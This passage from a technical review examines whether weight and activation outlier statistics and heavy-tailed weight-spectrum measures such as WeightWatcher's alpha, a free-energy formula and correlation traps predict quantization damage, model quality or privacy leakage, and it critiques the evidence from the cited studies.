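The researchers' comparison used outliers at the output of the last block, but in the models of He and colleagues the most extreme outliers rarely occurred in the final layers. A measure averaged over all layers might have done better. Six optimizers are also very few points for a correlation. Still, anyone who had used these statistics to choose among the models would have chosen badly.

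Outlier-Safe Pre-Training also used Muon, and its model still performed well at 4 bits. So Muon by itself does not make a model easy or hard to round, and the other changes Park and colleagues made may matter more than the optimizer. The SOAP results are easier to reconcile. SOAP helped at 125 million weights in the study by He and colleagues, and it also beat AdamW at that size in the test by Vlassis and colleagues. It collapsed at 760 million weights.

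### Following the error through the layers

An outlier statistic describes how badly one layer's numbers will round. The output of a model depends on what later layers do with that error, so Vlassis and colleagues compared the rounded and unrounded models layer by layer. If h is the hidden state after layer ℓ in the original model and ĥ is the same state in the rounded one, the relative error is

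$$R_\ell = \frac{\lVert \hat{h}_\ell - h_\ell\rVert^2}{\lVert h_\ell\rVert^2} = A_\ell + B_\ell + C_\ell$$

A is the error inherited from earlier layers after it has passed through this one, B is the new error from rounding this layer, and C is the interaction between them. The *gain* of a layer is its inherited error divided by the error that entered it:

$$G_\ell = \frac{A_\ell}{R_{\ell-1}}$$

Differences in gain can easily outweigh differences in new error. Suppose every layer of one model adds an error of 0.01 with a gain of 1, and every layer of another adds 0.002 with a gain of 1.5. If the interaction is negligible, the total error after ten layers is 0.10 in the first model and 0.23 in the second.

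In a linear layer, the gain is the squared ratio of how much the weight matrix stretches the error to how much it stretches the signal. For example, the matrix with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2) triples the length of (1, 1) and leaves (1, −1) unchanged. A signal along (1, 1) and an error along (1, −1) therefore give a gain of 1/9, and swapping their directions gives a gain of 9. Rounding hardly changed how strongly the matrices could stretch a vector, so nearly all the variation in gain came from the directions of the signal and the error.

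In the 760M models, error inherited from earlier layers made up nearly all of the total. Linear layers had the highest gain in models trained with Muon and the lowest in those trained with AdamW and Shampoo. This would explain how Muon's models could have small outliers and still collapse. The error at the last layer also correlated strongly with accuracy after rounding.

That correlation is useful for diagnosis but not for prediction, because computing the final error requires rounding the model and running both versions on the same text, and by then one could simply test the rounded version. The analysis also leaves open why training with Muon produces matrices that amplify the error.

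### A model that became fragile as its weight outliers shrank

Armstrong (2026), in *When Flat Minima Fail*, followed Pythia-160m through its training. Armstrong rounded the weights of each of the model's 154 published checkpoints to 4 bits, in groups of 128 that share a step size, and kept the activations at full precision. The *gap* is the percentage by which rounding raises perplexity.

| Training step | Perplexity before rounding | 4-bit gap | 8-bit gap | Learning rate, % of maximum |
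| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 7,000 | 42.8 | 5.9% | 0.06% | 99.9% |
| 70,000 | 33.7 | 11.4% | 0.11% | 57.2% |
| 77,000 | 33.4 | 12.7% | 0.11% | 50.2% |
| 100,000 | 34.0 | 47.0% | 0.20% | 29.0% |
| 120,000 | 34.9 | 158.4% | 0.56% | 15.7% |
| 143,000 | 35.3 | 517.1% | 0.79% | 10.0% |

The unrounded model barely changed over the last 66,000 steps, but its 4-bit copy went from slightly worse to useless, with a final perplexity of about 218. Armstrong also measured the excess kurtosis of the weights at 16 checkpoints. It rose to 27.9 at step 87,000 and then fell to 3.3 by the end. The damage was worst when the weights looked nearly normal, so a scan for extreme weights would have given its strongest warning too early and weaker warnings as the damage grew.

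Armstrong suggests that late training moves the weights to positions between the 4-bit levels, and cites the small 8-bit gap as evidence that the coarse grid causes the damage. The numbers seem to fit a simpler explanation, that the model became more sensitive to any small change in its weights. Near a minimum, loss rises roughly with the square of such a change. The 8-bit steps are about 17 times finer, so they should increase loss by nearly 300 times less. The final 4-bit gap corresponds to an increase of 1.82 in log-loss, which predicts an 8-bit gap of about 0.6%, close to the measured 0.79%. 8-bit rounding also became more damaging late in training, with its gap growing sevenfold after step 77,000.

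Misalignment with the grid could not easily produce such a large change either. Weights scattered at random between two levels have an average squared error of Δ²/12. If every weight sits exactly halfway, the worst case, the error is Δ²/4, only three times as large. The increase in log-loss from rounding grew about fifteenfold between steps 77,000 and 143,000. These are rough estimates, because the quadratic rule may fail for errors as large as those of 4-bit rounding.

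Armstrong also restarted training from step 70,000 under different learning-rate schedules. At step 100,000, the gap was 16.7% in the run that repeatedly raised the rate back to its maximum, compared with 12.3% in the control run. But the control run was meant to continue the original training, so its gap should have reached 47%. It used about 8,000 tokens per step instead of 2 million, and its unrounded perplexity rose to 44. The comparison is therefore weak evidence of how a schedule would affect real training.

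### Learning-rate decay and a sharper minimum

Evidence from much larger models also points to sensitivity. In *Training Dynamics Impact Post-Training Quantization Robustness*, Catalan-Tatjer, Ajroldi and Geiping (2025) rounded the weights of hundreds of checkpoints from six families of open models, which had up to 32 billion weights and were trained on up to 15 trillion tokens. They used GPTQ, a *calibrated* method, which runs sample text through the model and chooses the rounded weights to change each layer's output as little as possible.

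SmolLM3, a model with 3 billion weights, gives the clearest evidence because its developers kept the learning rate constant for most of training and lowered it only at the end. The damage from 4-bit rounding rose quickly at first, stayed fairly level for trillions of tokens, and then rose sharply as the learning rate fell. The unrounded model was still improving at that point, which counts against Armstrong's proposal that the trouble begins when the model stops improving. In Pythia-160m, the learning rate fell throughout the plateau in performance, so that run alone cannot show which of the two caused the damage.

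Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues tested earlier researchers' conclusion that models become harder to quantize as they see more data. They trained a model of 160 million weights and lowered the learning rate after different amounts of text, from about 10 billion to 100 billion tokens. After the decay, quantization did similar damage in every case. In other runs that reached a similar loss before rounding, a higher learning rate led to less damage. A model made by averaging checkpoints from a constant-rate run was worse at full precision than one trained with a decayed rate, but better after 3-bit rounding.

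The researchers' proposed explanation is curvature, meaning how steeply the loss rises as the weights move away from their trained values. Several measures of curvature rose sharply when the learning rate fell. Models trained at lower rates had smaller rounding errors but were damaged more by the rounding. The researchers present curvature as a hypothesis because they did not change it independently of the training recipe.

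In these results, lower learning rates go with more damage from quantization, yet He and colleagues and Vlassis and colleagues both found that lower rates produce smaller outliers. A developer who lowered the rate to get rid of outliers might end up with a model that loses more when its weights are rounded.

### Why the results differ

The studies used different kinds of rounding, which accounts for much of the apparent conflict.

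| Study | What they rounded | Sample text used? | Did outlier measures match the damage? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dettmers and colleagues | Weights and activations, 8 bits | No | Yes, in the larger models |
| He and colleagues | Weights and activations, 8 bits | Yes, to set ranges | Mostly |
| Vlassis and colleagues | Weights and activations, 4 bits | No | No |
| Armstrong | Weights, 4 bits | No | No |
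| Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues | Weights, 3 and 4 bits | Yes | Not tested |

Dettmers et al. and Park et al. attribute quantization damage to outliers in the activations, while Armstrong measured kurtosis in the weights. A model can have unremarkable weights and extreme activations, so the Pythia result does not contradict theirs, as Armstrong acknowledges. Activation outliers can also magnify errors in the weights, even when only the weights are rounded. If one input coordinate is 100 and another is 1, an error of 0.01 in the weight that multiplies the 100 changes the output by 1, while an error of 0.5 in the other weight changes it by 0.5. Armstrong did not track activation outliers, so they may have contributed to the collapse.

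Calibration directly addresses this problem by reducing rounding error in the weights that multiply large inputs. Armstrong left it out to measure how well the weights tolerate rounding without correction. People who deploy 4-bit models often use a calibrated method, so the 517% gap may overstate the damage in their models. Calibration does not remove the effect of training, though. Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues found the rise during learning-rate decay even with GPTQ, which is a calibrated method.

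A statistic computed over a whole matrix can also miss the outliers that matter for quantization. In *Dissecting Outlier Dynamics in LLM NVFP4 Pretraining*, Dong, Fan and colleagues (2026) studied training in a 4-bit format where small blocks of values share a scale. They compared Qwen3 models with models that use a simpler form of attention that omits the usual exponentials. The simpler design had lower kurtosis over whole matrices but still had sharp spikes within single blocks, and those spikes determine which values the format rounds away. They also found that rounding turned a larger share of activations than of weights into zero.

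The remaining disagreement is about how rounding error becomes damage. An outlier measure relates to the size of the error where it arises, but the final damage also depends on how much later layers amplify that error and how sharply the loss responds to it. When outliers make the initial error enormous, as in the 13B model of 2022, they outweigh the other two factors. In models with moderate outliers, or at 4 bits, where every layer rounds coarsely, differences in amplification and sensitivity can reverse the ranking that outliers alone would predict.

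### What a trial quantization adds

The direct alternative is to round the model with the method its users will use and then test it. This measures the combined effect of the initial error, its amplification and the model's sensitivity, without needing a theory of which matters most. It can also take little compute, as Armstrong's test used no more than about 65,000 tokens of text per checkpoint.

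The result applies only to the model version and quantization method tested. In SmolLM3, training on longer texts reduced the damage from 3-bit rounding, a later stage of training on reasoning increased it, and fine-tuning on instructions and preferences reduced it again, so testing the base model would not establish how the chat model behaves. The quantization method can matter even more. A 1.5B model trained with Muon scored 47.75 after plain 4-bit rounding, but when Vlassis and colleagues trained such a model with simulated 4-bit rounding from the start, it scored 67.08, about two points below the unrounded version.

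A trial also needs more than one score. The 500M model trained with Shampoo had the best accuracy of the six after rounding but the worst loss, so whether it passed would depend on the test. Someone who needs the rounded model to keep refusing harmful requests has to test for that too.

Outlier statistics are more useful once a trial has failed, because they can show which coordinates to protect. During 4-bit training, for example, Dong and colleagues tracked the channels with persistently large values, corrected the rounding error there, and kept a few sensitive operations at higher precision. In a model with 1.3 billion weights, this reduced the excess loss relative to 16-bit training from 0.94% to 0.58%.

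## Heavy-tailed weight spectra as predictors of model quality

The outlier statistics used in quantization research describe a few extreme numbers. Another line of research uses the shape of a weight matrix's whole spectrum to support a much broader claim, that spectra alone show how well a network has been trained. Spectral measures work quite well within some groups of closely related models, but in other groups they have failed, and sometimes their relationship to model quality has reversed.

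### Fitting a power law to a layer

Unlike the spectrum of a random matrix, that of a trained layer usually has a heavy tail with no sharp edge. Researchers often describe this tail with a power law,

$$p(\lambda) \propto \lambda^{-\alpha}, \qquad \lambda_{\min} \le \lambda \le \lambda_{\max}$$

where p(λ) is the density of eigenvalues near λ and α is the tail exponent. If α is 2, eigenvalues near 100 are a hundredth as dense as those near 10. If α is 4, they are a ten-thousandth as dense. A lower α therefore means a heavier tail.

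One common way to find α is the Hill estimator, which uses only the k largest eigenvalues and the next one down. Hu, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Eigenspectrum Analysis of Neural Networks without Aspect Ratio Bias*, give it in a form equivalent to

$$\alpha = 1 + \frac{k}{\sum_{i=1}^{k} \ln\left(\lambda_{(i)}/\lambda_{(k+1)}\right)}$$

where λ₍₁₎ is the largest eigenvalue, λ₍₂₎ the second largest, and so on. Suppose the top four eigenvalues of a layer are 16, 8, 4 and 2, and k is 3. The logarithms of 8, 4 and 2 add up to 4.16, so α is 1 + 3/4.16, or about 1.7. For a layer whose top four are 4, 3, 2.5 and 2, the sum is only 1.32 and α is about 3.3.

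WeightWatcher, an open-source program developed by Charles Martin, automates this kind of analysis. It fits α by maximum likelihood and chooses the starting point λ_min by trying many values and keeping the one whose fitted curve is closest to the actual eigenvalues. The program needs only the model file.

### What the exponent is supposed to show

The theory behind WeightWatcher, *heavy-tailed self-regularisation*, holds that training builds correlations into a weight matrix at many scales, and that these correlations produce a heavy tail in its spectrum. *Predicting Privacy Leakage from Weight Spectral Density* (Preen and Smith, 2026) summarises the usual interpretation of α: a value between 2 and 4 indicates a well-trained layer, a value below 2 suggests overfitting, and a value above 4 suggests that the layer is under-trained and still close to random.

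The boundaries vary between publications. Martin, Peng and Mahoney (2021), in *Predicting trends in the quality of state-of-the-art neural networks*, treat values of α well above 6 as the warning sign and report that nearly all layers in an earlier set of networks fell between 1.5 and 5. Martin and Hinrichs (2025), in *SETOL*, argue that exactly 2 is ideal and marks the border between generalising and overfitting. They derive α from statistical mechanics and test their assumptions on a small three-layer network. This derivation could explain why α works, but an inspector can't use it to estimate how often a sound layer falls outside the range.

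To score a whole model, WeightWatcher averages over layers. The simplest score is the mean of the α values. *Weighted alpha* also takes account of the size of each layer's largest eigenvalue:

$$\hat{\alpha} = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L} \alpha_l \,\log_{10} \lambda_{\max,l}$$

Lower is supposed to be better for both scores, but only weighted alpha depends on the scale of the weights. If every entry of a weight matrix W grows tenfold, the eigenvalues of WᵀW grow a hundredfold. α stays the same, but the layer's contribution to weighted alpha rises by 2α before averaging. A normalisation step after the layer can cancel the rescaling entirely, so weighted alpha can change a great deal while the network's output stays the same.

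### Rankings within a family

Martin and colleagues analysed hundreds of public models whose accuracies others had already reported. Their most detailed comparison covers 34 image classifiers in four series, each containing models that share a basic design and differ mainly in depth. The table gives R², the share of variation in test error that a straight-line fit explains, for weighted alpha and for the logarithm of the largest eigenvalue alone.

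| Series | Models | Weighted alpha | Largest eigenvalue |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| VGG | 6 | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| ResNet | 5 | 0.96 | 0.90 |
| ResNet-1K | 19 | 0.89 | 0.74 |
| DenseNet | 4 | 0.98 | 0.99 |

These are strong fits, but the groups are small. A measure unrelated to quality would put four models in perfect order, forwards or backwards, one time in 12. The 19 ResNet-1K models are better evidence, and there the exponent does seem to add information beyond the largest eigenvalue. But deeper models in a series also tend to be more accurate, so ranking them by number of layers, without computing any spectra, might have done nearly as well.

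Comparisons between model families are harder because α depends on the architecture. In the VGG models, it rises from about 2 in the early convolutional layers to about 5 in the later ones. In the deepest ResNet, it stays near 2 until almost the last layers, while in the DenseNets it varies irregularly and reaches 8. Martin and colleagues advise caution when comparing very different architectures.

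A further problem is that weighted alpha, which should be lower for better models, ranked OpenAI's original GPT above the better GPT2-small. According to Martin and colleagues, the two models have the same number of layers, but OpenAI trained GPT on a deficient dataset and GPT2-small on a larger and better one. Weighted alpha was 7.01 for GPT and 9.62 for GPT2-small. GPT even scored better than GPT2-xl, the largest model in the series, which had a weighted alpha of 7.17. Martin and colleagues traced GPT's low value to many of its layers having an unusually small largest eigenvalue, which reduces weighted alpha.

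Plain α correctly ranked GPT2-small above GPT, because many of GPT's layers had very large exponents while every layer of GPT2-small was at 6 or below. Martin and colleagues therefore recommend weighted alpha for ranking well-trained models and plain α for spotting badly trained ones. This is awkward for an inspector, who would have to know whether a model is well trained before choosing which score to use to find out.

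### A formula for the last layer

Wilson, Hodgkinson and colleagues (2026), in *Why Heavy-Tailed Weight Spectra Predict Model Quality*, start from a standard idea in Bayesian statistics. They split a network into its last weight matrix and the earlier layers, which turn an input into a set of features. Good features make the correct training answers probable on average over all plausible values of the last matrix. The *free energy* is minus the logarithm of that averaged probability, so lower is better.

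Computing it normally requires the training data. Wilson and colleagues remove this requirement by assuming that the network fits its training answers exactly, and does so with the smallest last-layer weights that can. The last matrix W then carries the needed information about the features. Any remaining terms are equal for all models trained on the same data, so they drop out of a comparison. For a model with m outputs, and with λ₁ to λₘ as the eigenvalues of WᵀW, this leaves

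$$F = \frac{c}{2m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\lambda_i \;-\; \frac{1}{2m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\ln\lambda_i \;+\; \frac{1}{2}\ln\frac{2\pi}{c}$$

The first term penalises large weights and the second penalises eigenvalues close to zero. The constant c sets the balance between them. The value of c that minimises F is one divided by the mean eigenvalue, and substituting it gives

$$F = \frac{1+\ln 2\pi}{2} + \frac{1}{2}\ln\frac{A}{G}$$

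where A is the arithmetic mean of the eigenvalues and G is their geometric mean, the m-th root of their product. Only the second part varies between models.

For the spectrum (1, 1, 1, 1), both means are 1 and the variable part is 0. For (4, 1, 1, 0.25), the arithmetic mean is 6.25/4 = 1.5625. The product is 1, so the geometric mean is 1, and the variable part is half the logarithm of 1.5625, about 0.22. The geometric mean never exceeds the arithmetic mean, so the variable part is never below 0, and it equals 0 only when all of a model's eigenvalues are equal.

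### Why equal eigenvalues and heavy tails can both look good

This seems to contradict the theory that Wilson and colleagues set out to explain, because a heavy tail means very unequal eigenvalues and the formula penalises inequality. The formula also gives pure noise a good score, although a network with random weights has learned nothing. By the Marchenko–Pastur law, a large random matrix with four times as many rows as columns has a variable part of only about 0.07, which is better than that of (4, 1, 1, 0.25).

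The formula assumes that the network fits its training data. Wilson and colleagues point out that random weights will generally not fit a complex training set, so a trained network cannot reach the random spectrum. Among the weights that do fit, the formula ranks highest those whose spectrum is closest to random. On this account, a heavy tail results from learning, and a good model's tail is no heavier than the task requires.

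They make the argument precise with a family of heavy-tailed distributions with parameters κ and β. For a matrix of given shape, the ratio κ/β sets the average eigenvalue when the smallest eigenvalue is near zero. The free energy has a single minimum in that ratio, so a spectrum can be too heavy or too light. With the ratio at its best value, the free energy keeps falling as κ rises, and in the limit the distribution becomes the Marchenko–Pastur law.

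So the two claims mostly concern different comparisons. A low α helps distinguish a trained layer from one that is still nearly random. The free energy is for comparing networks that have already fitted their data, and among those it does not support a simple rule that heavier tails are better. The two measures also depend on different parts of the spectrum. If the smallest eigenvalue in the example falls from 0.25 to 0.0025, the variable part of the free energy rises from 0.22 to 0.78, but α stays the same because the tail of large eigenvalues has not changed.

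### How well the formula predicts accuracy

For current image classifiers from the torchvision library, the rank correlation between free energy and accuracy was −0.71. This matches the prediction that lower free energy means higher accuracy. The correlation was −0.77 for six Qwen3.5 language models, with 2 billion to 397 billion weights, on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam. It was −0.66 for six Pythia models on LAMBADA.

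The −0.71 figure excludes two classes of image models on which the formula did not work. One is vision transformers, for which Wilson and colleagues suspect that splitting the network into features and a last layer is too crude. The other is models that apply dropout just before the last layer, which may stop correlations from forming in that layer's weights. The correlations below are with accuracy, so a useful measure should be negative in every row.

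| Image models | Free energy | Weighted alpha | Mean alpha |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Older weights (VGG, ResNet, DenseNet) | 0.48 | −0.87 | 0.54 |
| Current weights, without the two excluded classes | −0.71 | 0.53 | 0.58 |
| Dropout before the last layer | 0.00 | −0.45 | −0.08 |
| Vision transformers | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.77 |

None of the three measures has the right sign in every case. The free energy fails in the top row largely because of VGG, which uses dropout before its last layer. Excluding such models is reasonable if an inspector can tell from the architecture that the formula does not apply. But the theory did not predict the failure on vision transformers, and the formula could fail on a new architecture for a reason nobody has thought of yet.

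Weighted alpha's change of sign between the top two rows is more damaging. The sets contain different model families, which may explain part of the change, but ResNet appears in both. Weighted alpha ranked the ResNets perfectly (−1.00) with the weights Martin and colleagues used in 2021, but the correlation is −0.20 with the weights torchvision now distributes. The architecture is the same and only the training has changed. Wilson and colleagues suggest that developers have tuned the newer weights so finely that they have become over-regularised in some sense. If so, weighted alpha was measuring something about the training methods of its time that happened to correlate with accuracy.

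There are other reasons to be cautious about the language-model results. The derivation assumes that a model fits its training data exactly, which large language models usually do not. Their vocabularies are also larger than their hidden states, so Wilson and colleagues had to use a second version of the formula, which they say does not directly allow comparisons between models of different widths. The six Qwen models differ greatly in size, and ordering them by number of weights would presumably predict the ranking of their exam scores at least as well.

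### Following one model through training

Wilson and colleagues also tracked individual ResNet50 models trained on small images. After the training error had reached zero, the free energy closely followed the test error, with correlations above 0.9. The test error was lowest when the tail parameters passed through the predicted optimum. This looks like a way to detect overfitting from the weights.

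The measure still depends on test data, because the calculation fixed the constant c using the weights from the epoch with the lowest test error. Finding that epoch requires the test errors that the measure is meant to predict. Setting c separately at each epoch, which needs no test data, gave very poor correlations for the image models. Wilson and colleagues list this as a limitation and hope to derive c in advance.

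This difficulty did not arise with the Pythia models, where either way of choosing c worked. For Pythia-1B and Pythia-12B, the correlation with error during training was above 0.96, but many quantities rise or fall steadily as a language model trains, and any two of them will correlate. Deeper layers gave mixed results. In Pythia-12B, most query and key matrices correlated strongly in the wrong direction, so an inspector who relied on those matrices would conclude that the model had been getting worse.

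### Do spectra predict privacy leakage?

All of these tests concern accuracy or error. Preen and Smith tested how much a model reveals about the individuals in its training data, which is closer to behaviour. Secure facilities that hold medical or other sensitive records need to know this before they release a trained model.

The standard test is a *membership inference attack*, an attempt to determine whether a particular record was in the training set. In their version, Preen and Smith trained 64 reference models, some with the record and some without it, and checked which group the target model's output resembled more. Training so many models takes a lot of compute, and a measure that picked out the risky target models with little compute would save much of the work.

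They trained 44 small networks on CIFAR-10, a set of labelled images, and 44 more on Volkert, a table of numerical features. Each set of 44 combined 11 network shapes with two learning rates and two levels of weight decay. One of their measures is *stable rank*, the sum of the eigenvalues divided by the largest. It is high when the eigenvalues are close to equal, so it is 4 for (1, 1, 1, 1) but about 1.6 for (4, 1, 1, 0.25). Another is the *log α-norm*, the logarithm of the sum of the eigenvalues, each raised to the power α.

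The table shows rank correlations with two measures of attack success. The overall score covers every threshold. The strict score is the share of members that the attack identifies while wrongly flagging only one non-member in 1,000. The generalisation gap is the difference between performance on training data and on new data.

| Measure | Overall, images | Overall, table | Strict, images | Strict, table |
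| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stable rank | 0.87 | 0.60 | 0.02 | −0.44 |
| Alpha | −0.08 | 0.61 | −0.36 | −0.37 |
| Log α-norm | −0.50 | 0.10 | −0.55 | −0.41 |
| Generalisation gap | 0.68 | 0.54 | 0.04 | −0.34 |

On both datasets, stable rank predicted overall leakage better than the generalisation gap, the usual sign of overfitting. Combining the two worked better still. The gap and the logarithm of stable rank together explained 82% of the variation in leakage on the image dataset and 62% on the tabular dataset. The spectrum therefore contains some information about leakage that the gap does not capture.

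Preen and Smith say that stable rank seems to act mainly as a proxy for a network's capacity, because it naturally rises with matrix size. For a square matrix of pure noise, stable rank is about a quarter of the width, so it is about 128 at a width of 512 units and about 512 at a width of 2,048. Their networks ranged from 512 to 4,096 units in width. Comparing only networks of equal width would show whether stable rank predicts model quality independently of size.

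The tail exponent α predicted the overall score poorly, with almost no correlation on the images. It correlated consistently with the strict score, but heavier tails went with *more* leakage. The theory links heavier tails to better generalisation, which one might expect to protect privacy. Preen and Smith labelled a network high-risk if the attack did at least 15 times better than chance on the strict score. Given one high-risk and one safer network, comparing their α values identified the riskier one about 75% of the time on the images and 74% on the table, where guessing would give 50%.

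That is useful for deciding which models to attack first, but too weak to clear a model for release. Preen and Smith also did not test the measures on held-out networks or apply a threshold from one dataset to the other. Their networks are simple stacks of layers, trained for 100 passes over the data, so the result may not hold for language models.

### When pooling models reverses the trend

In *Post-mortem on a deep learning contest*, Martin and Mahoney (2021) found that a relation between α and accuracy can hold in every group of models but reverse when the groups are combined. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox.

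| Model | Layers | Alpha | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 5 | 3.0 | 85% |
| B | 5 | 2.6 | 87% |
| C | 10 | 4.0 | 90% |
| D | 10 | 3.6 | 92% |

At each depth, the model with the lower α is more accurate. Across all four models, however, the two with the highest α are the most accurate, because greater depth raises both α and accuracy.

The contest supplied about 150 image classifiers in two sets, grouped by depth. Within each group, the models differed only in settings such as batch size, dropout and weight decay. In every group α fell as accuracy rose, as the theory predicts, although the relation was weak in some groups. Across all 54 models in the second set, however, α rose with accuracy.

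Martin and Mahoney reply that weighted alpha corrects this. The largest eigenvalue tracks changes in depth and α tracks changes in training settings, so a product of the two should handle both. It did in the second set, where its rank correlation with accuracy within the groups averaged −0.53. But in the first set, with 96 models, weighted alpha had almost no relation to accuracy in five of the six groups, and in the other its correlation was strong but had the wrong sign (+0.70). Plain α had the right sign in all six.

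Comparing models only with others of the same architecture avoids the paradox. This suits a developer who has trained 20 versions of one network and wants to pick the best, but someone who has downloaded a single model with a new architecture has no similar models to compare it with.

### Matrix shape and unstable fits

Even within one model, α values from different layers may not be comparable, because a more elongated matrix has a narrower spectrum even when it is random. Hu and colleagues give the example of the last layer of a ResNet18 image classifier, a 512 by 100 matrix. For a random matrix of that shape with entries of variance 1, the eigenvalues of WᵀW divided by the number of rows lie between about 0.3 and 2.1, compared with 0 to 4 for a square matrix. A well-trained layer of this shape can therefore look under-trained because it has a short tail and a high α.

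The proposed remedy is to cut every matrix into overlapping blocks of the same proportions, pool the blocks' eigenvalues, and fit α to the pool. This removes the obvious bias from differing matrix proportions. Most of the evidence that it helps comes from using α to build models, such as deciding how heavily to prune each layer, where the corrected values gave better results. Better pruning suggests that the corrected α compares layers more fairly, but it does not establish that α can rank finished models from different families.

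The fitted α can also be sensitive to where the tail is taken to begin. In the earlier example, the top four eigenvalues were 4, 3, 2.5 and 2, and using the top three, with the fourth as the cutoff, gave an α of 3.3. Using only the top two, with the third as the cutoff, gives 4.1, which would move the layer from the healthy range to the under-trained one. Real layers have hundreds or thousands of eigenvalues, which makes the estimate more stable, but the tail may contain only a small share of them.

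Martin and Mahoney call power-law fitting "very finicky" and recommend looking at the plots as well as the numbers. Some of the contest models had such short tails that fits from many different starting points were almost equally poor. According to Martin and colleagues, the method works very well for exponents (α) between 2 and 4 but is imprecise outside that range, especially above it. They add that a very large estimate still reliably indicates a large α, even if its exact value means little.

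That defence works for a coarse warning about single layers, but less well for averages, because Martin and Mahoney leave out any layer with an α of 8 or more, on the grounds that the fit is poor or the layer is close to random. Suppose nine of a model's ten layers have an α of 3. If the tenth has an α of 7.9, the average is 3.5, but if it has an α of 8.1, it is left out and the average is 3.0. The model would look better because one layer got worse, unless the inspector also reports how many layers the average omits.

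### How much six models can show

A correlation from a handful of models is a very rough estimate. Fisher's transformation gives an approximate margin of error for a correlation r over n models:

$$z = \tfrac{1}{2}\ln\frac{1+r}{1-r}, \qquad z \pm \frac{1.96}{\sqrt{n-3}}$$

Converting the two ends of the range for z back into correlations gives a 95% interval for r. For r = 0.77, z is 1.02, and with eight models the range for z is 0.14 to 1.90. The interval for r is therefore 0.14 to 0.96, so the relation could be very weak or nearly perfect.

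The Qwen3.5 result, whose strength was also 0.77, rests on only six models. The interval runs from −0.11 to 0.97, which includes zero. The formula is only approximate for rank correlations in a sample this small, but a direct count leads to a similar conclusion. Of the 720 ways to order six models, about one in 20 gives a correlation at least this strong in the predicted direction, and about one in 11 gives one at least as strong as the Pythia figure of 0.66. With 20 models, a correlation of 0.77 would have an interval of 0.50 to 0.90.

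Adding more Qwen models would narrow the interval less than the interval formula implies, because the formula treats models as independent draws and models from one developer are not independent. A correlation over 20 versions of Qwen would be good evidence about Qwen, but a claim about released models in general would need models from many developers. The study would also have to fix the layer, the formula for the spectral metric and the list of excluded architectures before looking at any test scores.

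## Spectral outliers found in OpenAI's gpt-oss models

Differences between models' spectra may reflect only size and architecture. Prakash and Martin avoid this problem by comparing each layer with a scrambled copy of itself. They found many correlation traps, which are outliers that remain after scrambling, in gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b. In three small models they trained, traps appeared as the models began to overfit. Whether the traps in gpt-oss are also related to overfitting depends on what the test measures.

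### Shuffling a layer and counting the outliers

The inspector first shuffles all the entries of a layer's weight matrix. This destroys any pattern that training built into the rows and columns but leaves the entries' values unchanged. The eigenvalues should then fill the Marchenko–Pastur interval, as those of pure noise do. Martin's program WeightWatcher fits the interval to the bulk of the eigenvalues and adds a small margin for the random fluctuation of the largest one (the Tracy–Widom correction). Any eigenvalue beyond the margin counts as a trap. The count varies slightly between shuffles, so Prakash and Martin average it over up to 50 of them.

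One layer in their experiments is a 200-by-200 matrix. If its entries have a variance of 1, the upper edge is at 4, and chance moves the largest eigenvalue by only about 0.1. Shortly before the network's accuracy collapsed, an eigenvalue appeared near 6.3. An earlier version of the study, *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking* (Prakash and Martin, 2026), gives this eigenvalue as about 10^6.5. That cannot be right for a matrix with a variance of 1, because its 200 eigenvalues add up to only 200.

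### Late overfitting in three small models

Some networks fit their training data quickly but do badly on new data for a long time, then suddenly improve. Researchers call this *grokking*. Prakash and Martin kept training long after grokking, and test accuracy eventually fell again while training accuracy stayed near 100%. They call this phase *anti-grokking*.

They saw this in three systems. The first is a three-layer network that learned to recognise handwritten digits from only 1,000 examples. It trained for 10 million steps of 200 images each, or about two million passes over the data. The second is a one-layer transformer that learned to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by a fixed number. The third is an eight-layer GPT-2-style model that had to combine pairs of made-up facts to answer questions it had not seen.

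In the first layer of the digit network, they counted 0 traps when it had only memorised its examples, 0 when it was most accurate on new digits, and 9 after that accuracy declined. The table gives averages over several checkpoints in each phase. The digit figures come from runs with different initial weight sizes, and their first phase includes checkpoints from before the network had fitted its training data.

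| System | Phase | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | Traps per matrix |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Digits | Memorising | 73% | 49% | 0 |
| | Generalising | 100% | 89% | 0 |
| | Late decline | 100% | 62% | 4.6 |
| Modular addition | Memorising | 100% | 40% | 0 |
| | Generalising | 100% | 97% | 0 |
| | Late decline | 100% | 68% | 4.9 |

The first and last phases can have similar accuracy scores, but traps appeared only in the last. In the GPT-2-style model, too, the number of traps began to rise at about the time the test loss started to increase from its minimum. Adding weight decay to the digit network cut the final number of traps in its first layer from an average of 7.5 to 2, and test accuracy fell much less. Weight decay also shrinks large weights directly, so this comparison cannot show that the traps caused the decline in accuracy.

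Prakash and Martin wrote in their earlier paper that test accuracy collapses back to chance. But the digit network still got about half of the new digits right, when chance would be 10%.

Prakash and Martin also found traps while the digit network was still generalising well. In one check of five checkpoints from that phase, they found an average of 2.3 traps across the network's three matrices, compared with 34 in the late phase. A rule that treats any trap as a sign of overfitting would therefore have flagged the network while it was working well. Traps can also accompany failures other than overfitting. Martin and Hinrichs produced a trap by training a small network at 32 times the normal learning rate, and its training accuracy fell along with its test accuracy.

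### What remains after a shuffle

Shuffling a layer's weight matrix preserves only its set of entry values. A "correlation trap" must therefore result from those values, not from a learned arrangement of the weights as the name suggests.

An experiment by Prakash and Martin supports this. They filled each matrix with entries drawn independently, with replacement, from the layer's own values, instead of shuffling them. A matrix made this way has no structure beyond the distribution of its entries. In the late phase it had 33.8 traps on average, compared with 34.0 after ordinary shuffling, and the two counts had a correlation of 0.9993 across 15 checkpoints. Prakash and Martin present this as evidence that the randomisation method makes no difference. It is also strong evidence that the distribution of the weights is enough to explain the traps.

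Very large entries are the likeliest cause. The earlier paper by Prakash and Martin proves that, in a large enough matrix with N rows and M columns whose entries have standard deviation σ, a single entry w guarantees a trap if

$$|w| > \sigma\left(\sqrt{N}+\sqrt{M}\right)$$

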